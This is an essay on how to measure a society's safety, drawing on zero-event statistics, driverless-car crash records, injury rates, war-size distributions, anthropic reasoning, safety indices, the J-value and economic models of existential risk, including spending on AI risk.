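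In *Is safety a subject for science?*, Hollnagel (2014) criticizes the convention of defining safety by what happens when it is absent. He calls this view Safety-I. A white paper from NHS England (2015) describes safety in this sense as a state where as few things as possible go wrong. Hollnagel would rather study what happens when things go right. He points out that if a task fails once in 10,000 times, there are 9,999 successes to learn from for every failure.

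He also thinks that successes can be counted, with some effort. This would help because analysts usually know how many accidents there were but often don't know how many times the same task went well. If two hospitals each gave five patients the wrong dose, but one gave 10,000 doses and the other 100,000, the first hospital's error rate was ten times higher. But a count of successes also leaves out how close each one came to failure. A landing where the pilot avoided a collision by two seconds counts the same as a routine one.

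### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Statisticians have a simple way to find out how much comfort to take from a clean record. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains it to surgeons who report that none of their patients has died. Suppose each operation has the same chance *p* of a disaster. The chance of *n* operations in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A large *p* would make such a clean record very unlikely, so we look for the value at which it would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

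(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *n* is more than about 30, the solution is close to

*p* = 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, if nothing has gone wrong in 300 operations, we can be 95 per cent confident that the risk is at most 1 in 100. Eypasch applied the rule to published reports of keyhole surgery on the appendix and gallbladder. None of them included a case in which a patient lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Yet the upper limits on that risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 120 in 1,000, because some of the surgeons had operated on so few people.

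The rule assumes that every trial carries the same risk, that one trial doesn't affect another, and that nobody picked the series because it had no failures. A surgeon who reports his first 50 operations only because they went well violates the last assumption.

Nielsen finds it impressive that 81 years have passed since Hiroshima and Nagasaki without anyone using nuclear weapons in war, but he warns that people who think the threat is over are "confusing a lacuna for a cessation". If each year is a trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent a year. At that rate the chance of nuclear use within the next century would be

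1 − (1 − 0.037)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

A yearly chance of one in a million is also consistent with the record, and would make nuclear use within a century very unlikely. So the chance of nuclear use within a century could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 98 per cent. Nielsen asks whether the world will go another 81 years without nuclear war. If the yearly chance is at its upper limit, the probability that it will is about 5 per cent.

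Even this wide range assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year's risk is independent of the last, and both assumptions are hard to defend. The risk was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in most other years, and tense years tend to follow one another. If the risk varies, 3.7 per cent is a limit only on its average over the past 81 years. It doesn't limit next year's risk, which new weapons and new leaders may change.

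The upper limit isn't a best estimate either. To get one, a statistician needs a *prior*, a judgement about how likely each possible value of the risk was before looking at the record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that the choice of prior matters a great deal when the record contains no events. Three commonly used priors that are supposed to be neutral give very different estimates when applied to the 81 years.

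| Judgement before seeing the record | Chance of nuclear use within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Every yearly risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 55% |
| Risks near 0 or 100% are more likely than those in between | 33% |
| The risk is almost certainly very close to 0 or 100% | Near 0 |

Winkler and colleagues conclude that none of these is neutral, and that people should use what they already know about the hazard. They also warn against using the upper limit just to be cautious. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three put the upper limit at 3 false alarms in 13,000 tests, and at that rate she had only a 1.8 per cent chance of being ill. With a better estimate of the false alarm rate, her chance was 5.3 per cent, so using the upper limit understated her risk.

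A government that treated 3.7 per cent as the real risk of nuclear war might frighten its rivals by building a missile shield it would otherwise have rejected.

The record on nuclear risk includes near misses as well as years without nuclear war. According to Nielsen, two Soviet officers each stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange. In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine, and in 1983 Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false. These incidents could be evidence that the world was lucky, or that it had people who made the right corrections. Either way, we learn more from them than from another year without incident. Waiting is not a practical way to measure risks this small, since it would take 3,000 years without nuclear use to show that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000.

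### Learning from car crashes

Records are much more useful when accidents are common. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes their simplest case. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, the cars would have to cover

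3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. At the time, according to Fortune (2016), no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

Even cars with half the human death rate would probably fail this test. They would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so they would have only about a one-in-five chance of completing it without one. Kalra and Paddock therefore concluded that developers might need to drive hundreds of billions of miles for some comparisons, and that test driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety before they went on sale.

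Injury records can show how safe a society is sooner than death records can, because injuries are much more common. Fortune's figures for 2013 are 2.29 million injuries and 32,028 deaths in 3 trillion miles driven, or about 70 injuries for every death.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's simplest case requires. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) gives the reduction as a percentage. Together these figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, a difference too large to be luck.

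Waymo's 82 per cent lower rate of injury crashes could still be partly the result of the comparison. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, but Fortune's national figures work out at only 0.8 injuries per million miles. Waymo's own rate of 0.7 injury crashes would look unremarkable beside that. The national average is a poor benchmark, since city streets have more junctions and pedestrians than motorways do, and many people never report minor injuries to the police. But the 82 per cent figure depends heavily on how Waymo allowed for such differences, and Loupia also advises caution about the method.

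In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, looked at about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but by only 35 per cent in San Francisco. So Waymo's cars almost certainly crash less than human drivers on the same kind of street, though how much less is harder to say.

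There is much less evidence on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the upper limit on their death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average. A single death would raise the limit to 1.75. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Crash statistics usually count every vehicle involved, including those that few people would blame, like this Waymo.

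Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) offers some indirect evidence about deaths, since serious crashes resemble fatal ones more than minor crashes do. Crashes with human drivers cause about 70 injuries for every death, and if that ratio also holds for driverless cars, they probably prevent many deaths. It may not hold, because software might avoid nearly all small collisions and still have a rare fault that kills several people at once.

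### When few injuries mean little

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had relied on the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety, and that this rate did not accurately reflect the danger of fires and explosions.

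Most refinery injuries are things like falls, cuts and strains. A company can prevent many of them with handrails and better gloves, but preventing a tower from overflowing takes working gauges, alarms and valves. A plant can neglect these for years before anyone gets hurt. On the roads, minor and fatal crashes share more of their causes, such as speed and inattention, so a decrease in one is stronger evidence of a decrease in the other.

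Countries can make BP's mistake too. A government that has reduced burglaries, falls and kitchen fires has done something worthwhile, but it hasn't learned much about how well the country is protected against a pandemic.

Injury rates can mislead even about the risk of injury. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020), by Matthew Hallowell and colleagues, examined 17 years of companies' injury records. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of injuries serious enough to record for every 200,000 hours of work, which is about what 100 full-time workers do in a year. The paper attributed 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in this rate to chance and found no discernible link between the rate and deaths.

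Chance alone can make a firm's injury count vary widely from year to year. Suppose a firm has 500 workers, and its real risk is one recordable injury per 100 workers each year. It should expect five injuries a year. Even if nothing about the firm changes, it will have two or fewer in about one year in eight, and eight or more about as often. A manager might therefore get a bonus or lose her job because of chance.

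This problem mostly disappears for a whole country. Fires killed 3,920 Americans in 2024. If those deaths were independent of one another, chance would seldom move the total by more than about 3 per cent, so the rise in the fire death rate since 2014 is too large to be luck. But this calculation fails for harms that come in a few huge events, however many people they kill. Twenty million war deaths may result from a single decision, so counting each death separately would make the record look far more informative than it is.

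### Has life become safer?

Nielsen says that safety has increased enormously on any plausible broad definition. Records of ordinary deaths strongly support him. A newborn could expect to live about 32 years at the death rates of 1900, and about 73 years at today's. In 1800 more than four in ten children died before their fifth birthday, and now fewer than one in 25 do. Luck can't explain a change this large, because tens of millions of people die every year, mostly from causes that don't strike everyone at once.

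Air travel has improved even more. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated in 2024 that one airline passenger died per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, but only one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. A single crash can distort the figure for one year, but it has little effect on a five-year figure based on billions of boardings.

War is the difficult case. Nielsen relies on the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of nearly every kind has declined. Pinker's evidence on murder is strong. The yearly rate fell from about 110 per 100,000 people in fourteenth-century Oxford to less than 1 in mid-twentieth-century London, and it fell similarly in many other places in Europe.

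Pinker's case about war rests partly on counting deaths as a share of the world's population. The Second World War killed about 55 million people, more than any earlier war, but after adjusting for population, he ranks it only ninth among history's worst atrocities. A rebellion in eighth-century China ranks first, with 36 million deaths by his count, equivalent to 429 million in the mid-twentieth century. Historians doubt the 36 million figure because it comes from comparing censuses, and many of the missing people may have been alive but beyond the reach of census officials. Pinker's other main evidence is that the great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War.

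Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who study the statistics of extreme events, argued in 2016 that a few decades of peace provide very little evidence about the risk of huge wars. They studied the conflicts of the past 2,000 years and found that the average size of past wars is far below the average we should expect, because the largest possible wars are too rare to appear in most records. They also found no trend in the time between major wars.

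The computer scientist Aaron Clauset published a similar analysis in 2018, based on 95 wars between states since the early nineteenth century. His estimate for large wars implies that a war ten times as deadly is about 30 per cent as frequent:

| Soldiers killed | Share of wars with at least 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| At least 10,000 | 100% |
| At least 100,000 | 30% |
| At least 1 million | 9% |
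| At least 10 million | 3% |

Wars in each row of the table are ten times as deadly as those in the row above, but only about a third as common. So the biggest wars account for most of the expected deaths, and someone who averages deaths over a period without such a war will miss most of the danger.

Clauset then asked how surprising the peace since 1945 would be if the underlying risk of war had never changed. He found that it wouldn't be surprising, because long quiet periods often occur by chance. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a trend.

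This doesn't mean that the risk stayed the same. Suppose wars on the scale of the world wars started twice a century on average before 1945, and that the rate then either stayed the same or halved. The chance of 81 years without such a war is about 20 per cent if the rate stayed the same and 44 per cent if it halved. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 69 per cent confident that the rate halved, which is some evidence for Pinker's view but far from proof.

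Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård gave a more optimistic reply in 2020. They used the same kind of records as Clauset but modelled wars of every size instead of concentrating on the largest. They found evidence that wars became less deadly, most likely around 1950. Their method is better at detecting a change because it uses more of the data, but the change may be in ordinary wars, which account for less of the expected harm. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal pointed out in 2014 that better military medicine saves many wounded soldiers who would once have died. Wars can therefore become less deadly even if they remain just as likely.

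Pinker had answered Taleb's criticism in 2012, saying that his book described a decline that had already happened and that he wasn't claiming another great war was impossible. This is a fair defence of the book, but it doesn't help Nielsen much. Safety concerns what could happen as well as what did, so a claim that people are safer from war needs evidence about the risk.

Nielsen's claim can survive a lot of uncertainty about war if safety means a low expected number of deaths. In a population of constant size with a life expectancy of 32, about 3.1 per cent of people die each year. With a life expectancy of 73, about 1.4 per cent do. The gain is roughly 1.75 percentage points a year. Now suppose that nuclear war is as likely as the rule of three allows, and would kill a tenth of humanity. The expected loss is

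0.037 × 0.1 = 0.0037

or 0.37 per cent of people a year, about a fifth of the gain. To cancel the whole gain, there would have to be a yearly chance of nearly 1.8 per cent that everybody dies.

But some plausible definitions give catastrophes more weight than their expected deaths. For example, someone might consider the end of humanity far worse than 8 billion separate deaths, because nobody would be born afterwards. If it counts as a hundred times worse, a yearly chance of extinction of about 1 in 5,700 is enough to cancel the gain. Records of past wars can't rule out a risk that small. So Nielsen is right about death rates, murder and air travel, and probably about expected deaths, but the records don't support his claim for every plausible broad definition.

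### The catastrophes nobody can record

Some philosophers think the record is biased as well as short. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so historians can only find that humanity has always survived. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this bias the *anthropic shadow* in 2010.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 1-in-2 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in nine cases out of ten. On average, 500 planets have the catastrophe and 450 of them lose all their inhabitants. That leaves 550 planets with historians, and only 50 of these have a catastrophe on record. The historians see a frequency of 1 in 11, although the real chance was 1 in 2.

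The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this doesn't bias our estimates, because our survival is itself evidence. Suppose we have found no catastrophe in our own planet's past, and are considering two theories:

- The deadly theory says that our planet had a 1-in-2 chance of a catastrophe, which would wipe out everyone nine times in ten.
- The mild theory says that it had a 1-in-11 chance of a catastrophe, which would always leave survivors.

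The chance of no catastrophe is 50 per cent on the deadly theory and 91 per cent on the mild one, so our clean record favours the mild theory. Someone who takes our survival for granted would compare only the planets with survivors. On the deadly theory, 500 of the 550 planets with survivors have clean records, which is also 91 per cent, so she would conclude that the record favours neither theory. The dispute is therefore about whether to treat our survival as something that might not have happened.

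John Leslie's example of a firing squad supports counting our survival as evidence of safety. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas we would never have been born if humanity had died out 50,000 years ago. That reply is weaker for recent dangers such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, because people who lived through it, like the prisoner, existed before the danger.

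The anthropic shadow also hardly affects the record of 81 years without nuclear use, because most uses of nuclear weapons would leave plenty of survivors to record them, as Hiroshima did. It could, however, affect estimates of the chance that a nuclear war kills everyone.

For natural dangers, such as asteroids and volcanoes, humanity has a much longer record. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that a species that has survived for 200,000 years almost certainly faces a natural extinction risk below 1 in 14,000 a year, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Because we can study our own record only if we have survived, it could make the risk look too low, so they also compared it with how long other mammals and extinct relatives of humans lasted. The comparison supports the low estimate of natural risk, but it doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, which have existed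 for only 81 of those 200,000 years.

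## How a measure of a society's safety could be built

A statistics office that wanted to publish a figure for a country's safety would have good records of ordinary deaths and only estimates for disasters that have never happened. Before collecting any data, it would have to decide:

- which harms to count: deaths alone, or also injuries, burglaries and fear
- which people to count: residents alone, or also tourists, foreigners harmed by the country's exports and people not yet born
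- what period to cover: last year, or the next hundred
- what environment to assume: the dangers the country really faces, or those a typical country faces, which would show more clearly what its institutions contribute
- whose probabilities to use for events too rare to count
- what weights to give to different harms

These decisions are easy for a road death rate, but each is open to dispute for a measure of a whole society's safety. A road death rate counts deaths on the country's own roads over one year, uses no probabilities and gives every death the same weight.

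### Dashboards and indices

The office could publish several figures side by side and let readers combine them. *Safety*, a chapter of the 2008 Social Report by New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, gives four: deaths from assault, the number of crime victims, fear of crime, and road casualties. The ministry used a survey to count crime victims because many crimes, especially violence at home, go unreported to the police.

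A dashboard like this needs no weights for the figures it includes, but it gives a weight of zero to everything else. The ministry put workplace accidents in a different chapter, and none of its four figures concerned earthquakes. In February 2011 an earthquake in Christchurch killed 185 people. All four figures could have improved every year until then even if nobody had strengthened buildings against earthquakes.

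The choice of figures can also change. In 2006 the Ministry of Social Development reported the killing of children, but it later reported assault deaths at all ages. If fewer children and more adults were killed, the earlier figure would show safety improving and the later one would show it getting worse. The later figure covers more people, but a government could make a similar change to hide bad news.

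The ministry put fear of crime on the list because it wanted people to feel secure as well as be safe. It admits that fear doesn't necessarily match the real risk, so a reassuring advertising campaign could improve one of the four figures without preventing any crime.

An index goes further and combines the figures into one score. Suppose two countries have these scores out of 100:

| | Everyday safety | Catastrophe readiness | Total at equal weights | Total at weights of 0.3 and 0.7 |
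|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 52 |
| Country B | 55 | 60 | 57.5 | 58.5 |

A leads if everyday safety gets more than four-ninths of the weight, and B leads if it gets less. An index's publisher could print this threshold next to the ranking so readers could see whether their own weights would change the order.

Even with fixed weights, adding a country to an index can reverse the ranking of two others. Many indices give the worst country 0 and the best 100. Suppose readiness has a weight of 0.6 and the other score 0.4, and B leads A by 58 to 56. A third country then joins the index, and is so badly prepared for catastrophes that the publisher has to double the length of the readiness scale. A's readiness score rises from 40 to 70 and B's from 60 to 80. A now leads by 74 to 70, although nothing has changed in either country.

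The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, publishes the Global Peace Index every year. The index combines 23 indicators, from murders to arms exports. A panel of experts chose the weights, and the index has long given 60 per cent of the total weight to peace within a country and 40 per cent to peace with other countries. It leaves out fires, car crashes and disease, which is reasonable for an index of peace.

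It would have a worse problem as an index of safety, because it mixes harms with protections. Murders count against a country, and so does having more police per person, since a peaceful country shouldn't need many. If a country hires more police and they prevent murders, it does better on the murder indicator and worse on the police indicator. Whether its overall score improves then depends on the panel's weights.

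### Targets for aviation

Aviation regulators avoid most of these problems by measuring something much narrower. Where jets fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically, the international target is at most five fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of that separation. This *target level of safety* specifies the harm, the exposure and the surroundings, and needs no weights.

Regulators check whether an airspace meets the target by monitoring how accurately aircraft keep their height and how often crews fly at the wrong level, then calculating the chance of a collision from that. Counting collisions would take too long. In an airspace with 10 million flight hours a year, the target allows one accident every 20 years, and by the rule of three it would take 60 years without an accident to show that the airspace met it.

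This works because collisions between aircraft at different heights happen in a few well-understood ways. But states struggled to set an acceptable level of safety for their aviation as a whole. Setting such targets for every industry wouldn't add up to a target for the country. For example, flying has a target per flight hour, so it allows twice as many accidents if people fly twice as much.

### Weights from working hours

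To compare unlike risks, somebody has to choose an exchange rate between them. In *Origin and Development of the LQI* (2012), Lind and Nathwani, engineers at the University of Waterloo in Canada, object to choosing one arbitrarily. They criticise the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, income and education, for giving the three equal weight without a reason. Their own Life Quality Index, or LQI, grew out of a colleague's remark in 1990 that what really matters is how long people live and how much money they have to enjoy it:

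LQI = *E* × *G*^*q*

Here *E* is life expectancy, *G* is income per person, and *q* says how much income matters compared with length of life. Lind and Nathwani get *q* from the time people spend working. Suppose people work for a fraction *w* of their lives. Their income is proportional to *w* and their free time to 1 − *w*, so the quality of their lives is proportional to

*w*^*q* × (1 − *w*)

This is greatest when *w* = *q*/(1 + *q*). If people have chosen the hours that suit them best, we can work backwards from their hours:

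*q* = *w*/(1 − *w*)

People in rich countries work for about an eighth of their whole lives, including nights, childhood and retirement, so *q* is about 1/7. In a later version that allows for income from capital, *q* is about 0.2. At that value, living 1 per cent longer is worth about 5 per cent of income. For someone with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $50,000, an extra 0.8 years is worth about $2,500 a year.

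The value of *q* depends partly on whether time spent on sleep and other necessities is counted. One engineer left out eight hours a day for these and got 0.3. Lind and Nathwani reply that people can choose to sleep less, so all 24 hours should count. In a test on 26 American safety rules, the same 14 were worth their cost for any *q* between about 0.1 and 0.25. This range includes most of the proposed values, but not 0.3.

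The LQI has a defect as a measure of a country's safety. It measures welfare, so a higher income can offset a shorter life in the score. If people in one country live for 80 years on $20,000 a year and people in another live for 75 years on $40,000, the second country scores about 8 per cent higher.

It is more useful for judging whether a protection is worth its cost. Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues developed the *J-value* for this purpose:

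*J* = actual spending ÷ the most that the LQI can justify

Suppose a protection would lengthen the lives of 10,000 people by an average of 0.01 years, or about four days. They have 40 years left on average and incomes of £30,000. The most that each should pay is

£30,000 × (0.01 ÷ 40) ÷ 0.2 = £37.50 a year

or £375,000 a year for all of them. If the protection costs £750,000 a year, its J-value is 2, and people are paying twice what it is worth. University of Bristol's *Why we need a new science of safety*, an article by Thomas, gives a J-value of over 100 for a British nuclear clean-up plant that went ahead. Three breast cancer drugs had J-values below 0.05, yet the authorities wanted to review whether they were worth buying.

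*J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (2017) applies the method to people who had to leave their homes permanently. After the Chernobyl accident, the authorities moved about 115,000 people in 1986 and another 220,000 after 1990. The J-value supports moving between 26 and 62 per cent of the first group and nobody in the second. According to the University of Bristol, even the 900 people at greatest risk in the second group would have lost only three months of life expectancy by staying. The J-value also doesn't support moving any of the 160,000 people who had to leave for a long time after the Fukushima accident.

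This is useful guidance for the next accident, since losing a home is also a serious harm. But the calculation counts only the years of life that people would lose to radiation, not the fear felt by those who stay in a contaminated town. Also, in the spring of 1986 nobody could estimate their doses as accurately as researchers did later.

Britain's workplace safety regulator asked the economist Michael Spackman to assess the J-value. This method uses the number of hours people work to estimate what they would pay to avoid death, although many people can't choose their hours. Spackman (2009), in *Review of the J-value literature*, called its derivation ingenious but too simplistic to compete with the established methods, which use surveys or wages. The J-value method put the value of preventing a death at two to three times the £1.22 million that the British transport ministry then used. According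 to ONR's *Review of the J-value literature*, a summary from Britain's nuclear regulator, economists across the government broadly agreed with Spackman.

Thomas objects that the government's figure is the same for a 20-year-old as for a 90-year-old. Spackman answers that officials who want to count years of life can already use the values that health economists have worked out. In their reply to the review, Thomas and Jones also pointed out that Spackman himself recognised inconsistencies in how regulators apply the figure.

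Suppose a country adds public holidays, so that work takes up an eleventh of people's lives instead of an eighth, and incomes stay the same. Because *q* depends on working hours, it falls from 1/7 to 1/10, and the J-value justifies 43 per cent more spending on every protection. Yet people may have wanted longer holidays without changing their minds about any risk, although a defender could say they have shown that they value time more and money less.

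Nielsen guessed that safety engineers might already have an approach that works across different technologies. He was partly right, because Thomas and his colleagues have used the J-value for trains, drugs, nuclear waste, mad cow disease and petrol fumes. But each J-value applies to a single protection, and adding up the J-values of a country's protections wouldn't show how safe the country is. The J-value is also the same whether people die separately or together, since that makes no difference to their life expectancy.

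### The chance of surviving

For catastrophes, a society's safety can be expressed as its chance of getting through a given period without one. If the risk is 0.1 per cent every year, the chance of surviving a century is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90.5%

A society with a constant 0.1 per cent risk of destruction each year has a 90.5 per cent chance of surviving a century. At 0.2 per cent a year, the chance is 81.9 per cent. The lower risk makes survival about 1.1 times as likely over a century, but 2.7 times as likely over 1,000 years (36.8 per cent instead of 13.5). Anyone who compares two societies' chances of survival therefore has to specify the period.

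A related quantity, *cumulative hazard*, is easier to add up. It is the sum of the risks at each moment, and it determines the chance of survival:

chance of survival = *e*^(−cumulative hazard)

Cumulative hazard has a true zero and can be added across years and independent dangers, so "half the hazard" has an exact meaning. This resolves the problem of units that Kay joked about, but only for this kind of harm.

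*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of AI development, gives a unit to knowledge about safety. Each additional log 2 (about 0.69) of knowledge halves every later hazard. The model's reference scenario has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is a cumulative hazard of log 4. Adding log 2 of knowledge at the start would halve the hazard to log 2 and lower the chance of catastrophe to 50 per cent. Adding another log 2 would lower it to about 29 per cent. Two pieces of research that each halve the hazard therefore count as equal amounts of knowledge and can be added together, even though the first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 25 percentage points and the second by only 21.

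But to work out how many units of knowledge a particular piece of research contains, someone would have to know how far it reduces the hazard, which is the quantity they were trying to measure. A survival chance also leaves out everything short of a catastrophe, so a country's murder rate could double without affecting it.

### Safety as something an economy produces

Economists have built models in which people choose between consuming more and surviving longer. An early version by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* examines, comes closest to a literal supply of safety. It has two kinds of output, consumption *C* and safety goods *H*:

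hazard = constant × *C*^*ε* ÷ *H*^*β*

If both outputs double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(*ε* − *β*). With *ε* = 1 and *β* = 1.5, it falls by 29 per cent, and with *β* = 0.5 it rises by 41 per cent. A society in this model can therefore produce more safety goods every year and still become less safe. Humanity's long-run survival in the model depends on these two numbers, and the critique points out that there is little evidence about either.

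Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a different equation. Technology, *A*, sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share *x* of it and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous but profitable process:

hazard = constant × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

In their simulation, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. The table shows what can happen when technology doubles.

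| | Technology | Share consumed | Consumption | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| People consume everything | 2 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| They keep the hazard constant | 2 | 71% | 1.41 | 1 |
| They keep consumption constant | 2 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

A poor society will choose the second row, because it badly needs the extra consumption. As people get richer, another car matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up a growing share of their consumption for safety. If they choose well, the hazard first rises and then falls.

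Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if *γ* is higher, it is worth less than half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that in this model, humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if *γ* is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the hazard keeps falling, but so slowly that its total over time grows without limit, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

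In the simulation, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival when *γ* is 1.5. A ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people spend less time in the dangerous period. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

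The figure of 65 per cent is calculated from estimates and assumptions, not measured. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took *γ* from other economists' estimates, but chose *α* and *β* partly for a clear illustration, and set today's hazard at 0.1 per cent a year to match a figure the economist Nicholas Stern assumed in a review of climate policy. Doubling the hazard in every year would lower the chance of survival to 0.65², or about 42 per cent.

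They also assume that governments choose *x* as well as possible. They acknowledge that real policy may be much worse, and give an example in which safety policy doesn't respond to faster growth, which then makes catastrophe certain. Faster growth may also add to the danger when the risk comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth from AI. They find that the answer also depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value. If the number that measures this is above 1, the society should accept very little risk, however fast the growth. If it is 1 or less, the society should accept much more. So people who agree about every danger could still disagree about how much risk to accept, because they disagree about the value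 of extra money.

### How much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so perhaps a similar sacrifice would be worthwhile.

His main case assumes a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, as a single risk about ten years from now. Half of this risk is impossible to remove. Each year's worth of national output (GDP) that a country spends on protection halves what remains of the other half:

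risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(years of GDP spent)

Jones values a life at $10 million, gives no weight to future generations, and finds that the country should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. Over ten years this comes to 1.58 years of GDP, and it reduces the risk from 1 per cent to

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^1.58 ≈ 0.67%

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. If spending a year's GDP removed only a fifth of the removable risk, the country should spend 7.2 per cent of GDP. If the total risk were only 0.1 per cent, it should spend nothing. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. On average, the country should spend 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it should spend at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it should spend nothing, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

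Jones concludes that we are very likely spending too little. That seems right if his ranges are reasonable, because 1 per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the whole world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risks in 2020, though they think this leaves out a great deal. Even a hundred times as much would be $10 billion. But Jones chose the ranges himself, and treated barely effective protection as just as likely as very effective protection, so a result that appears in two-thirds of the runs doesn't necessarily have a two-thirds chance of being right.

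### What forecasters can supply

No record contains these numbers, so modellers have to ask people for them. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the exact question, so the wording alone could double the estimate. In Jones's model, doubling the risk from 1 to 2 per cent raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 23.2 per cent of GDP.

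Careful forecasters disagree even more. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, put it at 1 per cent. These estimates work out at about 0.08 and 0.013 per cent a year. The two groups argued for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

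A good record on elections and oil prices is some reason to trust a forecaster, but it doesn't show that she can tell a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-10,000 one. Forecasts of extinction can't be scored in the usual way, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. But forecasters can be scored on events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as whether a laboratory will report an escaped virus next year.

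Estimates of total risk also don't show how much the risk would fall if the government spent more, which is what a finance minister most needs to know. She could ask forecasters for two estimates, one assuming the government builds a vaccine factory and one assuming it doesn't. The difference would be a rough estimate of how much the factory would reduce the risk. Comparing several such proposals may be more reliable than estimating the total, because a forecaster who is too pessimistic about everything can still rank the proposals correctly.

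### One number or several

A minister dividing a budget has to weigh harms against one another, and with a single number she has to do it openly. But a number behaves differently when officials try to improve it than when they only observe it. The economist Charles Goodhart noted in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control.

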